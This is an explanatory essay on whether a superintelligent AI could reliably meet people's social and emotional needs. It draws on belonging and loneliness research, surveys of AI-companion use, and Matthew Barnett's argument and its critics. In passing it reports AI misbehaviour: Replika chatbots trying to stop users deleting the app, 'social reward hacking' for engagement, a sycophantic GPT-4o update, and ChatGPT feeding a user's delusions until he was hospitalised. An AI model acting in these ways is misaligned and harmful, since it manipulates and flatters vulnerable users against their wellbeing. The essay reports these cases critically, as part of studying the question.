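# Could a superintelligence reliably meet a person's social and emotional needs?

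## What it would mean for an AI to meet a person's social needs

An AI companion is a chatbot or robot that someone uses for friendship, affection or romance, whether or not its makers designed it for that. People have grown attached to chatbots since the 1960s, when a simple one called ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, and chatbots have become far better at conversation since. Writers on advanced AI disagree about how far that improvement could go. Some think a sufficiently capable system could learn what any person needs in a friend or partner and provide it better than people do. Matthew Barnett predicts in *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* that AIs will make better friends than humans "in practically every way". Others think each person's needs are too individual for any intelligence to predict. Still others object that a friend has to care, and that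 even a convincing imitation of caring is not a substitute.

This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the words "meet", "could" and "reliably", which people on all sides use loosely. A claim that is bold on one reading of these words can be nearly trivial on another, so this section first explains what they mean.

### Superintelligence and the AI of 2026

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, and counts social skills and wisdom as well as scientific creativity. A machine that excelled at mathematics but misread people's emotions would therefore not qualify.

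A superintelligence would not necessarily be a superhuman friend, even if it had superhuman social skills. Bostrom's definition only compares its abilities with people's. An AI could be better than every human at guessing what a stranger wants and still guess badly if the task is hard enough. If friendship requires something other than skill, superhuman skill alone would not be enough. Bostrom also left open whether a superintelligence would have conscious experiences, and some people in this debate think that is most of what matters.

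No existing AI system is superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at nearly everything, though the AI agents of late 2026 often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Estimates of how many people already use AI for company depend heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and only 4% used them for companionship. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that a much larger share, 27% of US adults who use the internet, had significant emotional or social interactions with AI. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ازدياد شعبية «رفقاء الذكاء الاصطناعي» في أميركا*, this broad category includes people who tell a chatbot their secrets,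 ask it for advice on important matters or rehearse a romantic conversation with it, and many of them would presumably not call this companionship. Teenagers use chatbots for company more than adults do. More than 70% of US teens use them for companionship, about half of them regularly, according to figures from the educational group Common Sense Media in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Chatbots Have Moved Quickly from Novelty to Daily Emotional Support* (2026).

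### What psychologists mean by a social need

A need differs from a want in that leaving it unmet does lasting damage to a person's health, behaviour or ability to cope, rather than causing temporary disappointment. In *The Need to Belong*, Baumeister and Leary (1995) argued from a long review of the psychological literature that people need relationships in this sense. They argued that people have a drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting bonds, and suffer more than passing distress without them. They also said that their hypothesis would be refuted if many people were found to live happy, healthy lives in social isolation.

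On Baumeister and Leary's account, the need has two parts, and both are necessary. A person needs frequent contact that is mostly pleasant, or at least free of conflict. The person must also see that contact as part of a stable, affectionate bond that will continue into the foreseeable future. Pleasant chats with constantly changing strangers don't meet the need, and neither does a devoted friend one never sees. Baumeister and Leary add that two conversations can look identical to an observer, but one can do more for the person because it takes place within such a bond.

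"The Need to Belong" (Baumeister and Leary, 1995) argues that a person in a relationship "must believe that the other cares about his or her welfare". Ideally the concern is mutual, but the paper treats it as plausible that mutuality is desirable rather than essential, and that the deciding factor is the perception that someone has a lasting concern for you. The word "believe" suggests that an AI companion might meet the need without actually caring. But the paper was about bonds between human beings, so it had no reason to consider what happens if the belief is false in every case.

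They expected nearly everyone to have the need, though people would differ in how strong it is and in how they express and satisfy it. Once people have enough close relationships, each additional one should add less. A new friend should eventually meet the need about as well as a lost one did, though building up shared history takes time.

Self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, leads to a similar view. It has three basic needs: competence (mastering something), autonomy (making choices that are authentically one's own) and relatedness, which Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, describe as the experience of belonging and feeling socially connected. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, used these needs to sort what people on Reddit say they get from chatbots.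 They put companionship and intimacy under relatedness, coping strategies under competence, and moral or spiritual reflection under autonomy. They acknowledge that Reddit posters may not resemble other users, but the sorting is useful because a single companion could meet some of these needs better than others. For example, an AI that made someone feel thoroughly connected while quietly making all of that person's decisions would serve relatedness at the expense of autonomy.

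The social and emotional needs in dispute are for friendship, affection, belonging and being understood, and they fall mostly under relatedness. Being understood has been studied in its own right. Harry Reis, a psychologist who studies close relationships, proposed "perceived partner responsiveness" as a theme that connects much of the research in his field. *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science* (Reis, 2007) describes it as a person's belief that a partner understands them, values them and cares for them, where caring means actively helping when a need arises. A later review, *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023), describes a sequence in which one person discloses something, the other replies, and the first then judges how much understanding, validation and care the reply conveyed.

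A reply counts for more when it responds to a part of a person that matters more to them. In Reis's example, a partner's admiration for your love of sushi probably does less for you than their respect for how you are trying to raise your children. So everyone has the need, but meeting it requires knowing what is central to the particular person.

*Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (WHO, 2025) defines loneliness as the painful feeling caused by a gap between the social connections a person wants and the ones they have. It distinguishes loneliness from social isolation, the objective lack of connections. A person can be isolated without feeling lonely, and many people feel lonely in company. The report estimates that loneliness affects one person in six worldwide and links it to more than 871,000 deaths a year.

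Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers measure it by questionnaire. *Single-item versus scale*, a comparison of measures on Canadian data, reports that they have produced more than 60 scales without agreeing on a best one. The main scales avoid the word "lonely". On UCLA's scale, respondents mark how often they have felt the way a statement describes, from 1 for never to 4 for often. One statement is "There are people who really understand me." A popular short version has three questions, about how often the respondent lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. Scores run from 3 to 9, and one study, *Oral health-related quality of life and loneliness among older adults*, counted anyone at 6 or above as lonely. People's scores are fairly steady over time. Russell's *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) reports a correlation of .73 between the same people's scores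 a year apart.

These instruments predate AI companions, so their wording can be hard to apply to someone who has one. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every night and comes to feel that it understands him may not know whether to agree that there are *people* who really understand him. The three-question version avoids this problem. If he stops feeling that he lacks companionship, his score falls, whether his companion is a person or a chatbot.

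### Feeling the need met and having it met

A loneliness score, then, records how a person reports feeling, but the dispute is also about whether the need is actually met. *Felt satisfaction* is the person's experience of having the need met, whatever is true of the companion. *Actual satisfaction* means that the need is in fact met, including any requirement about what the companion is, feels or does.

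How well a person's social needs seem to be met can differ from how well they are met, roughly as hunger can differ from nutrition. Someone can feel full on a diet that is slowly depriving them of iron, or ravenous an hour after an adequate meal. Similarly, a man whose wife is after his money may feel thoroughly loved until he finds out. Conversely, Reis cites evidence that insecure people defensively overlook or dismiss real warmth from their partners, so they get little comfort from the support they have.

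Reis summarizes the research on social support as showing that "feeling supported is more important than being supported". In his work with a colleague on married couples, how positively one spouse regarded their partner correlated with the partner's daily happiness in the relationship, at .39 in one direction and .50 in the other. Once the researchers took into account how well regarded the partner *felt*, the direct links shrank to .08 and .26. Affection seems to improve a partner's happiness mostly when the partner notices it.

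That result may not apply to AI companions. Each of these people had a real spouse with real opinions of them, and Reis stresses that actual support is one of the main things that make people feel supported. The study compares more affection with less, but it includes no one who felt loved by a partner incapable of love, as someone with an AI companion might.

Whether that case is a problem depends on what the need is for, and scholars disagree about this. Kirk and colleagues argue that a relationship with an AI gets its significance primarily from the user's perception of it, and that whether the AI reciprocates is "largely irrelevant". According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, nearly all philosophical accounts of friendship require mutuality. Many also require that the friendship be what it appears to be, which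 is why Iago should not count as Othello's friend. On a view like Kirk and colleagues', actually meeting the need requires little more than the person feeling that it is met, apart from whatever good or harm the relationship does them over time. On the philosophers' view, an AI could leave someone perfectly content without meeting their need for a friend at all.

Many current users already feel that AI meets some of their social needs. The Elon survey, which the polling firm YouGov ran in May 2026, included 1,000 people who use AI for emotional and social purposes. Nearly four in ten agreed that they sometimes talk to AI to feel less lonely, according to iDNES.cz's *Přibývá lidí, kteří sdílejí s umělou inteligencí osobní informace*. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that 43% agreed that the AI understands them as a person and 36% that it cares about their well-being. Understanding and care are two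 of Reis's three ingredients. Still, 59% would rather talk with friends or family, while 11% preferred the AI.

The wider public is warier. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 39% of US adults say chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% say they do more to help. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a person can feel better every evening and still be worse off by the end of the year. Both surveys measure opinion, so experiments are needed to measure how chatbots affect people.

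### "Could", "would" and "reliably"

The claim that an AI could meet someone's social needs if it tried is a *capability claim*. It is easy to confuse with the claim that the AI would try, because much of the worry about AI companions is about whether they would. Kirk and colleagues describe "social reward hacking," in which an AI uses social cues to get something its training rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, while harming the user's long-term well-being. Chatbots on the companion app Replika, for example, have tried to talk users out of deleting it. Such evidence is compatible with the capability claim, since a system skilled enough to keep users for bad reasons may well be skilled enough to be good for them. Even if the capability claim is true, it is still an open question whether any company would build an AI that tries.

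"Reliably" can mean that the AI succeeds for nearly everyone, that it keeps succeeding with the same person over decades, or that it succeeds in crises as well as on ordinary days.

An AI that suited 99% of people worldwide would still leave out about 80 million. The individual differences that Baumeister and Leary describe matter because people who share a need may want it met in very different ways.

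To meet a person's social needs for decades, an AI would have to adapt as the person changes and stay available. Kirk and colleagues collect reports of users who were heartbroken when a company changed its rules on sexual content, distressed when a service went down for maintenance, and grieving when one closed for good. None of these failures came from a lack of social skill, so whether they count against the claim that a superintelligence could meet these needs depends on whether "could" includes keeping the service running and unchanged for forty years.

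Crises deserve separate treatment because people's need for others grows in them. According to Baumeister and Leary, illness, danger, nightfall and disaster all seem to increase the wish to be with others. An AI that met a person's needs on 99.9% of days would still fail on about fifteen days over forty years. Those failures would matter little on ordinary days, but they could also fall on the day of a serious diagnosis and the two weeks after it. An average satisfaction rating would look the same in both cases.

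An invented case shows how an AI can meet a person's social needs in one of these senses and fail in another. Halina is a translator who lives alone. From the age of 44 she talks most evenings with an AI companion that remembers everything she has told it, teases her about her deadlines and has learned that she wants to hear about a draft's flaws before any praise. Twenty years later she would still say it knows her better than anyone. Then her brother drowns. The AI's messages are tactful, but she cannot bear to read them. She sleeps on a cousin's sofa for two weeks and does not open the app. The two sides would disagree about whether the AI chose its words badly or whether no words from it would have helped. Either way, it succeeded over decades and failed in the crisis. If Halina had filled in the three-question scale every January, she would probably have scored 3 each time, and her scores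 would not have reflected those two weeks.

Her neighbour Tomas uses the same AI and finds it dull. He goes months without speaking to it, but when he has a panic attack at three in the morning, he calls it because it answers at once and has never failed to calm him. It works for him in crises but is no company on an ordinary day. Neither of them could know whether it works for nearly everyone. To learn that, somebody would have to find out how many people are like Halina, how many are like Tomas, and how many tried it once and never went back.

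## The case that a capable enough AI could be anyone's friend

In a January 2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in advanced AI, Matthew Barnett wrote that AIs might come to make up most of a typical person's social circle. He was arguing against the idea that status will be the only scarce thing left once artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can) has made food and housing plentiful. People who hold that idea expect humans to spend their time competing with each other for rank. Barnett answered that AIs would take part too, as friends, lovers and rivals.

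Set out in steps, the argument for AI friends runs like this:

1. What makes someone a good friend is a set of traits and behaviours, such as empathy, patience, humour and remembering what the other person has told them.
2. A machine can learn traits and behaviours of this kind.
3. Developers can train an AI towards them on purpose, and the AI will not get tired, forget things or have needs that compete with its friend's.
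4. So a capable enough AI will equal human friends and then surpass them.
5. It can do this for anyone.

Barnett endorses the first four steps. He writes that AIs can be "explicitly trained to embody the traits we most value in relationships", without people's inconsistency. He is more careful about the last step, predicting only that *most* people will come to accept AIs as peers. The claim that an AI could be anyone's friend needs separate support, which most of the arguments below are meant to provide.

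### The friend who turns out to be a robot

Barnett expects people to object that a friendship with an AI would feel fake. In reply, he asks you to imagine discovering that your closest friend has been a robot all along. He suspects you would be deeply confused and have a lot of questions, but would still care about the friend, because the shared memories and emotional connection would remain. If he is right, a friendship is not spoiled just because one friend is made of silicon.

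He is probably right about the reaction, although he offers no data. But in his story the friendship came before the discovery. People who use AI companions know from the start that they are talking to an AI, so any attachment has to form despite that knowledge. A commenter under the post similarly argued that a relationship with an AI could feel authentic without the person judging it to be authentic, because that judgment depends on what you know about the other party as well as how they have behaved.

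The story also lets you assume that the robot is fond of you. Many people would conclude that they had never had a friend if they learned that the robot had never felt anything, and that a company had written its warmth into it to stop them cancelling a subscription. Their memories would be the same. Only their belief that the friend cared would have changed, and Baumeister and Leary thought a person must have that belief for the need to be met.

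Barnett also thinks the doubters' unease comes from "skepticism about AI capabilities", a belief that no machine could do the things that make humans good company. This is a fair account of some people. Someone who tried a chatbot a few years ago, and whose name it forgot overnight, may well be judging all future AI by a weak example.

Some objections to AI friendship are not about the AI's skills. One commenter thought that an AI could become as good as you like at displaying emotion and still offer no true connection, because its inner processes would not share the origin of human ones. The same commenter was willing to count a human brain emulated on a computer as a possible friend, so running on a computer was not the problem. Alexander Prvulovich, in his essay for the Institute for Ethics in AI, objects in a similar spirit that an AI would have to be a friend before it could be a better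 one. Both reject the premise that friendship consists of traits and behaviours. Making the AI more capable would not answer them unless the extra capability brought with it whatever they think is missing.

People might also be unwilling to befriend an AI. Barnett expects the change to resemble the spread of smartphones, which was slow at first before they became ordinary. A commenter thought nuclear power was a better comparison. By this commenter's account, it was better than most of the alternatives in the 1960s, but the public rejected it out of a disgust at radiation that went far beyond the real risk. If people refused to talk to an AI, it couldn't relieve their loneliness, however good its conversation would have been.

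### Tiredness, forgetting and competing needs

Barnett's claim that AIs would surpass human friends relies on AIs lacking human failings. The easiest part to accept is that they don't get tired. Software is as patient at three in the morning as at noon, and its ten-thousandth conversation about the same divorce need not be shorter than its first.

Barnett conceded that language models at the time had no robust long-term memory, which made a meaningful long relationship with one "effectively impossible", but he said the limit was temporary. In the same month UnHerd (2025) quoted a user who was about to marry an AI companion and planned to role-play a pregnancy because the companion had brought up a honeymoon baby. "Will he remember it exists?" the user wondered. Ten months later a Straits Times writer tried Nomi, an app that promised companions "with memory and a soul" (*A fake friend AI companions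 are exactly that*, 2025). Storing everything a person says is not hard to engineer, but knowing which remark from four years ago to bring up tonight, and which to leave alone, takes judgement, which the AI would have to learn like any other skill.

The claim about competing needs is harder to accept, because even if an AI has no needs of its own, the company that runs it does. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion products turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design, and that users form deep attachments while the product's structure rules out a reciprocal relationship that respects their autonomy. Users are also much less likely to hear about the company's need for revenue than about a human friend's sick child or early start. But this is mostly evidence about what companies would build, so it doesn't refute the claim that a capable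 enough AI could be anyone's friend.

One worry that does apply to that claim is that human friends' competing needs are part of what gives their help its meaning. If a friend with two jobs and a toddler drives three hours to sit with you after a funeral, you can see from the drive how much you matter to her. An AI that can hold a million conversations at once gives up nothing by talking to you, so it can't show you the same thing that way. It could show regard in other ways, and perhaps those would work as well, but it isn't obvious that having no other obligations makes for a better friend.

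AIs may also have failings that people lack. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) analyses four of them. The relationship has no natural endpoint, whereas human friendships can fade when someone moves away or loses interest. The maker can discontinue the product, which has already left some users grieving. The companion may show high attachment anxiety, which in a person would mean clinginess and a constant fear of being left. And users may feel that they have to protect it. The paper proposes causes and harms for each trait, but it calls these links speculative and offers them as hypotheses to test. Better training could presumably remove the clinginess.

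People do not seem to want a companion without any human limitations. When the Straits Times writer asked her Nomi companion, Danielle, for a Thai olive fried rice recipe, Danielle offered to look it up instead of just producing it, as a search engine would. This helped make her seem like a person. UnHerd reports that users can edit a companion's behaviour with instructions such as "Argue with me, then make up", which someone who wanted an infinitely patient friend would not write.

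### Fitting an AI to one person

The main argument that a capable enough AI could be a friend to anyone, and not just a better friend than most, is that it could be made to fit each person. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, largely regardless of whether their sense of humour would appeal to a particular stranger. A human friend therefore arrives with a temperament already formed, and the two of you can adjust only slightly. An AI has only the temperament its makers give it or let it acquire, so in principle they could fit all of it to one person. In his essay "Interpersonal Entanglement", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worries about what people would lose if made-to-order partners replaced human ones, but his objection is not that such partners would be impossible to make.

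Fitting of this kind is still crude. The Straits Times writer customised Danielle by asking for someone "deep, intelligent, extroverted, and positive". An AI could do better by knowing the person better. A close friend who sees you for two hours a week will spend about 1,000 hours with you in ten years and forget most of what you said. An AI that you talk to for an hour every evening will spend more than 3,600 hours with you in that time, and it can keep every word. If you let it read your messages and your diary, it will have evidence that few friends have. It could also compare you with millions of other people and notice, say, that you joke less when you are worried about money.

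The AI would therefore have more evidence, but only of a certain kind. A friend has seen you with your mother and knows which of your stories you have embellished over the years, because she was there. An AI gets your own account of most things, and people leave out what embarrasses them or what they have never noticed about themselves. How much extra data helps anyone predict a single person is also an empirical question, and the research gives some reason for caution.

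The more interesting supporting argument does not assume that the AI has superior knowledge. People meet each other's needs every day with modest insight. Your best friend has probably given you presents you never used, mistaken your tiredness for anger, and recommended a film you hated. If a friendship can last thirty years with this level of understanding, being a good friend cannot require a perfect model of the other person. An AI would only have to understand you as well as a decent, somewhat distracted person does.

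The ELIZA program, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, gives the argument some support because someone wanted to confide in it even though it had no insight. It matched keywords and turned people's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But wanting to confide in a program for an afternoon doesn't show that it could meet your needs for years.

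The argument from modest insight overlooks that human friends are not a random sample of the people we meet. *A robot will never be your best friend* (Washington Examiner, 2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he thinks the average American has fewer than three friends. If he is even roughly right, most people meet hundreds of possible friends and become close to only the few who happen to suit them.

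A toy calculation shows how much this choosing can improve the fit between friends. Suppose that how well a stranger would suit you follows a bell curve, and that you get to know 100 strangers and keep the one who suits you best. On average, that person will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, a better fit than over 99% of strangers. If you are a bad judge, and your impressions correlate only 0.5 with the real fit, the person you pick will still average about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, a better fit than nearly nine strangers in ten. Trying many people can therefore find you a well-suited friend even if neither of you understands the other especially well.

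Human friendship is therefore evidence only that modest insight is enough between people who have already found that they suit each other. An AI companion offered to everyone has not been selected this way, so it may need more insight than a human friend to become as close. The calculation exaggerates the problem somewhat, because friends have to choose each other and the best candidate may not want you. Choice also can't fully explain closeness, since many siblings and assigned college roommates become close without having chosen each other.

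The point also partly helps the AI's case, because its users could choose among personalities as people choose friends. A person can try out many artificial personalities more easily than many human acquaintances, and without the humiliation of being turned down. But the defender can no longer infer that the task must be easy because your friends manage it without much understanding.

### Patience, and the people whom others find difficult

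The claim that an AI could be anyone's friend has to include people who have trouble with every friend they try. The most specific suggestion about how an AI could help them is in the comments on Barnett's post. Kaj Sotala appears to have written it, since a later commenter imagines "a Kaj Sotala 2" writing about the same subject a generation later. Sotala was a researcher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and now works as an emotion coach and writer.

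He begins by suggesting that people who fixate on status are usually insecure, and that if everyone could have a close friend or lover in an AI, feeling unconditionally loved would make status matter much less. Another commenter doubted that validation makes people secure, and predicted that without radically better psychological techniques, many people would always find a way to feel insecure.

Sotala's answer relies on attachment theory, the branch of psychology that studies what people learn to expect from those closest to them. Securely attached people expect others to be there when needed. Insecurely attached people expect rejection or disappointment, so they may test a partner, accuse her or withdraw. The partner gets hurt or angry, which confirms their fears. Good experiences in adulthood can revise these expectations, and Sotala cites an interview-based study by Olufowote, Fife and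 Whiting (2019) of how adults earn a secure attachment. But insecure people have trouble getting such experiences because of how they treat the people who might provide them. An AI that had endless patience and never felt attacked would not react as the partner did, so it would not confirm their fears and the cycle would stop.

He acknowledges that more insecure people resist such change more, and he speculates that the most severe cases, including some people with personality disorders, would need new psychological methods. One reply objected that about half the population will always be more insecure than average. That is true, but if everyone became twice as secure, they would all be better off, even though half would still be below the new average.

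A more awkward problem is that the lesson may not transfer to human friendships. Someone who finds that an AI never leaves, however they behave, may learn this only about AIs, while human friends will still leave. The AI's patience would then give the person one good relationship but do little for their others, and whether that counts as success depends on whether one is enough.

Endless patience has also gone badly wrong. *AI friends too cheap to meter* describes a man named Tan who had long talks with ChatGPT about everything from game theory to indigenous knowledge, and came away each time feeling brilliant and chosen. He talked to it more and to other people less. ChatGPT entertained every far-fetched hypothesis he had, and he ended up in hospital, convinced that every object around him, including a robotic therapy cat, was a living being in a simulation. His human friends got him to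 seek help. Sotala had in mind something closer to an expert therapist, who would be patient with Tan without agreeing with him. A lonely user may not be able to tell the difference, even though it is large.

### A friend with a life of its own

Tan's chatbot is an extreme case of what another commenter expected of AI friends in general, that they would be "overly pliable and lack independent lives". Developers could train an AI to seem more independent, and people would probably find it more interesting. But the commenter argued that such an AI would be less independent, because it would only seem independent in order to please its friend. This would make the friendship a superstimulus, an exaggerated imitation that attracts people more than the real thing. A companion that argues and makes up at its user's request is a small example, because the user typed in its temper.

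Barnett replied that people's preferences will shape the AIs that companies train. Most people already dislike the idea of a fake friend, so there should be plenty of demand for AIs that are not superficial or pliable. Those AIs would "literally be independent in the same functional sense that humans are". He presumably means that such an AI would have its own opinions and projects, and would act on them even when its friend would rather it did not. He also pointed out that many people avoid addictive drugs because they want a richer life, so artificial friendship that acts as a superstimulus won't be the only kind unless it proves irresistible.

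The commenter replied with two doubts. One was that people don't demand authentic AI friends because they already have authentic human ones. That may be true of the commenter's acquaintances, but it hardly fits lonely people, who have the most to gain.

The commenter's other doubt was technical. Engineers train an AI by adjusting it step by step to reduce a numerical measure of error, known as a loss. Human independence did not come from a loss, and the commenter could not see how to write one for it. This doesn't prove that it is impossible, because evolution had no measure for independence either. It selected for having descendants, and still produced people with stubborn opinions and peculiar hobbies. An AI might likewise acquire a life of its own as a by-product of training for something else. But then nobody would have chosen what that life was like, and it might not leave much room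 for you.

The evidence about demand is mixed at best. Kirk and colleagues report that CharacterAI, a platform for AI companions, said in 2024 that it handled 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth as many as Google Search, and that its users spent on average four times as long with it as people spent with ChatGPT. So pliable companions were already a success. Users' ratings have not pushed AI towards independence either. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered people, and traced part of the problem to a training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Someone can sincerely want an honest friend and still give the flattering answer a thumbs-up after a bad day. Barnett's comparison with drugs supports him insofar as many people choose the harder and better thing, but many others don't, and a claim about "anyone" has to include them.

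Even if companies did build independent AIs, it would be hard to claim that one of them could be *anyone's* friend, because a friend who is independent in the way people are can turn you down. If the AI is free to find Tomas tedious and stop answering him, he can't rely on it. If it isn't, its makers fixed its affection in advance, and the objection that it is pliable applies again. One commenter wondered less whether humans would want to date AGIs than whether AGIs would want to date humans, and asked whether creating a conscious being whose core motivation is to date you would be a form of slavery.

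Defenders do have an answer, and their best example is parents. A mother does not choose which baby she has, and most people would think something had gone wrong if she felt free to walk away. People don't call her love fake for this, and she can still have a career, bad moods and strong opinions about her son's choices. Perhaps an AI's fondness for someone could also be fixed while the rest of its life was its own. This would make it as reliable as a parent, but some people want a friend because a friend, unlike a parent, did not have to like them.

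A last objection in the thread is about trust. The commenter imagines that you have been friends for many years with a woman called Josie and an AI called Mark12, and that an authoritarian government is now after you. You might go to Josie for shelter because you know roughly where her kindness comes from. She is human, with instinctive feelings much like yours that don't change overnight. You would hesitate to ask Mark12. It has been just as kind, but you can't tell what rules it ultimately follows, and an update could turn it into something else without changing its manner. The commenter adds that untrustworthy people tend to give themselves away eventually, but an AI might never do so.

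Greater social skill makes this problem worse, because the more charming an AI can be, the less you can infer about its aims from its charm. Developers could perhaps compensate by putting an AI through thousands of staged emergencies, which nobody can do to Josie. The user would then have to trust the developers, who can't hide from the government any better than Mark12 can.

### Better than human friends

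Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, worries about AI because he accepts much of the optimists' view of what it will be able to do. In his essay *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, which he warns readers not to expect much rigour from, he argues that the most significant effects of AI will come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well", rather than from rogue machines that threaten human survival. He expects people to depend on each other less and less as a result. He also objects to using the human mind as the benchmark for intelligence, since humans are only one species of African ape in a vast space of possible minds. If he is right about this, and if greater intelligence helps with friendship, there is reason to think that AIs would become better friends than even a good human friend.

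Williams calls these systems tools, while Barnett expects them to be peers, but their forecasts can look much the same from outside, with people spending their evenings with AIs. Williams has since told Yascha Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, that AI will affect nearly everything, including people's social relations, but that it is very hard to be confident about how any of this will unfold.

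His worry shows that the word "surpass" is ambiguous. AIs could become better company than people because AIs improve or because people get worse at being company. If everyone has a patient listener at home, fewer people will need to put up with a friend's bad moods, and fewer will get any practice at it. Cooperman (2026), in *We Failed Each Other Long Before AI*, thinks something like this happened before chatbots arrived, and asks why people let their relationships become "so perfunctory and self-absorbed that a machine could offer better". An AI could be better company than a neglectful friend and still leave a person's need for friendship largely unmet.

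The argument depends on several premises that neither Barnett nor the supporting arguments establish:

- Friendship consists entirely of traits and behaviours, so that nothing about what the friend feels, or is, matters separately.
- People who know from the start that their friend is an AI can become as attached to it as Barnett's imagined person was to the hidden robot.
- Knowing far more facts about someone makes an AI a much better friend to them, and the gains do not run out early.
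- An AI can do without the long process of mutual choosing that human friends go through, or can find a substitute for it.
- Training can reward what is good for a person over decades, although what developers can most easily measure is what the person liked today.
- An AI can be independent enough to be a real friend and still be available to everybody who wants one.
- Whatever works for most people will also work for those whom human friends have failed.

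## The objection that each person's needs are too particular to predict

Halina's AI companion learned that she wants to hear about a draft's flaws before any praise. It could not have worked this out from her age and occupation, since many translators in their forties want the praise first. People who doubt that an AI could be anyone's friend can use cases like hers to argue that what one person needs from a friend is particular to that person, and that a system can't learn most of these needs, however much it knows about people in general.

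This objection could hold even if a superintelligence read faces, voices and diaries better than any human. If nothing it can observe indicates what a stranger needs, more intelligence won't help, just as even the best card player can't name the top card of a shuffled deck.

At its strongest, the objection combines three claims:

- People differ in what they need from a friend or partner.
- Much of what a person needs is unknown even to that person, and appears in no data.
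- Needs form and change within a relationship, so some of them don't exist until the relationship does.

The objection starts from the differences between people, because if everyone wanted the same kind of friend, an AI could learn from a million users what to offer the next one. It also claims that people have hidden needs, which an AI couldn't find by asking them what they want or reading their messages. A man may say that he wants someone easygoing, mean it, and be happiest with a friend who argues with him about everything. Even perfect data about him would miss a need that hasn't formed yet. Suppose two friends fall into the habit of a phone call every Sunday, and ten years later one of them is miserable whenever she misses it. Nobody could have discovered her need for that call before they met, because she didn't have it. Kirk and colleagues similarly describe relationships between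 people and AIs in which preferences "evolve through mutual influence".

Researchers have not measured how predictable a person's needs in a friend are, but they have tried to predict related things, such as who will be attracted to whom, which couples are happy, how children's lives turn out, and how a particular person will answer a question.

### Measuring how particular a liking is

The word "idiosyncratic" sounds too vague to test, but a statistical model of pairs gives it a fairly exact meaning. Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, sets out the social relations model, which splits how one person responds to another into separate effects. For liking, it looks like this:

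A's liking for B = group mean + A's actor effect + B's partner effect + relationship effect + error

The actor effect is how much A likes people in general, compared with the rest of the group. The partner effect is how much others generally like B. The relationship effect is the part of A's liking for B that these two don't explain, and it is specific to the pair. Kenny's example of an actor effect is Sandy, who tends to trust others. If she trusts one colleague more than you would expect from her trusting nature and that colleague's good reputation, the difference is a relationship effect.

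Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each spend an evening with Dev, Ema and Finn, and rate it from 1 to 9.

| | Dev | Ema | Finn | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Chloe | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Average received | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The group mean is 5. Ana gives 6 on average, so her actor effect is +1. Finn receives 4 on average, so his partner effect is −1. You would therefore expect Ana to give Finn 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. She gave him 7, so the relationship effect is +2. Chloe's actor effect is −1, so you would expect her to give Finn 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. She gave him 1, so the relationship effect is −2.

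A matchmaker who knew only the averages would introduce Ana to Dev, because people tend to like him. Ana would have a decent evening, but she would have had a better one with Finn, the least popular person there. Her taste is idiosyncratic in this sense, whereas Chloe's grumpiness and Dev's charm are not, because they apply to everybody.

The squared distances of the nine ratings from 5 add up to 28. Actor effects account for 6 of this, partner effects for another 6, and relationship effects, the idiosyncratic part, for 16, or 57%. With real people, part of that 57% would be error. For example, Ana may have rated Finn higher because he happened to tell her a good joke. A single rating for each pair cannot separate a lasting affinity from one good evening, so researchers ask several questions about each meeting or arrange more than one meeting.

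The arithmetic is the same if we replace the people in the columns with ways of behaving, such as teasing someone, giving advice, or leaving them alone for a day. A large relationship effect then means that the approach most people like best can be wrong for you.

A large relationship effect can still be predictable. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* treats it as the interaction between actor and partner, and an interaction can have a simple cause. If Ana likes Finn because they both play chess, anyone who knew that they both played could have predicted it. So the objection holds only if relationship effects are both large and hard to predict from what is known about each person separately.

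### Speed dates and the limits of questionnaires

Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tested both points. They studied 163 American undergraduates in 2005 and another 187 in 2007. Each student filled in a half-hour online questionnaire on personality, values, attachment style, well-being, how attractive they thought they were and what they wanted in a partner. A week or two later they went on about twelve four-minute speed dates. After each date they rated how much they liked the person, how sexually attracted they were, and how likely they were to say yes to seeing the person again.

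Even after four minutes, relationship effects (how one particular person struck another) accounted for the most variation in these ratings, at 31% to 36%. Partner effects explained 23% to 26% and actor effects 12% to 14%, and the rest was error.

The researchers then tried to predict each component from the questionnaires. They used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages thousands of decision trees, each built on random parts of the data. The method can detect combinations of traits that nobody thought to look for, such as extraverted men appealing mainly to women with low self-esteem. The models explained roughly 5% to 18% of the variation in how much people desired others, 18% to 27% of the variation in how much others desired them, and −4.6% to 1.3% of the variation in relationship effects. A negative figure means that the model did worse than predicting the average for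 every couple.

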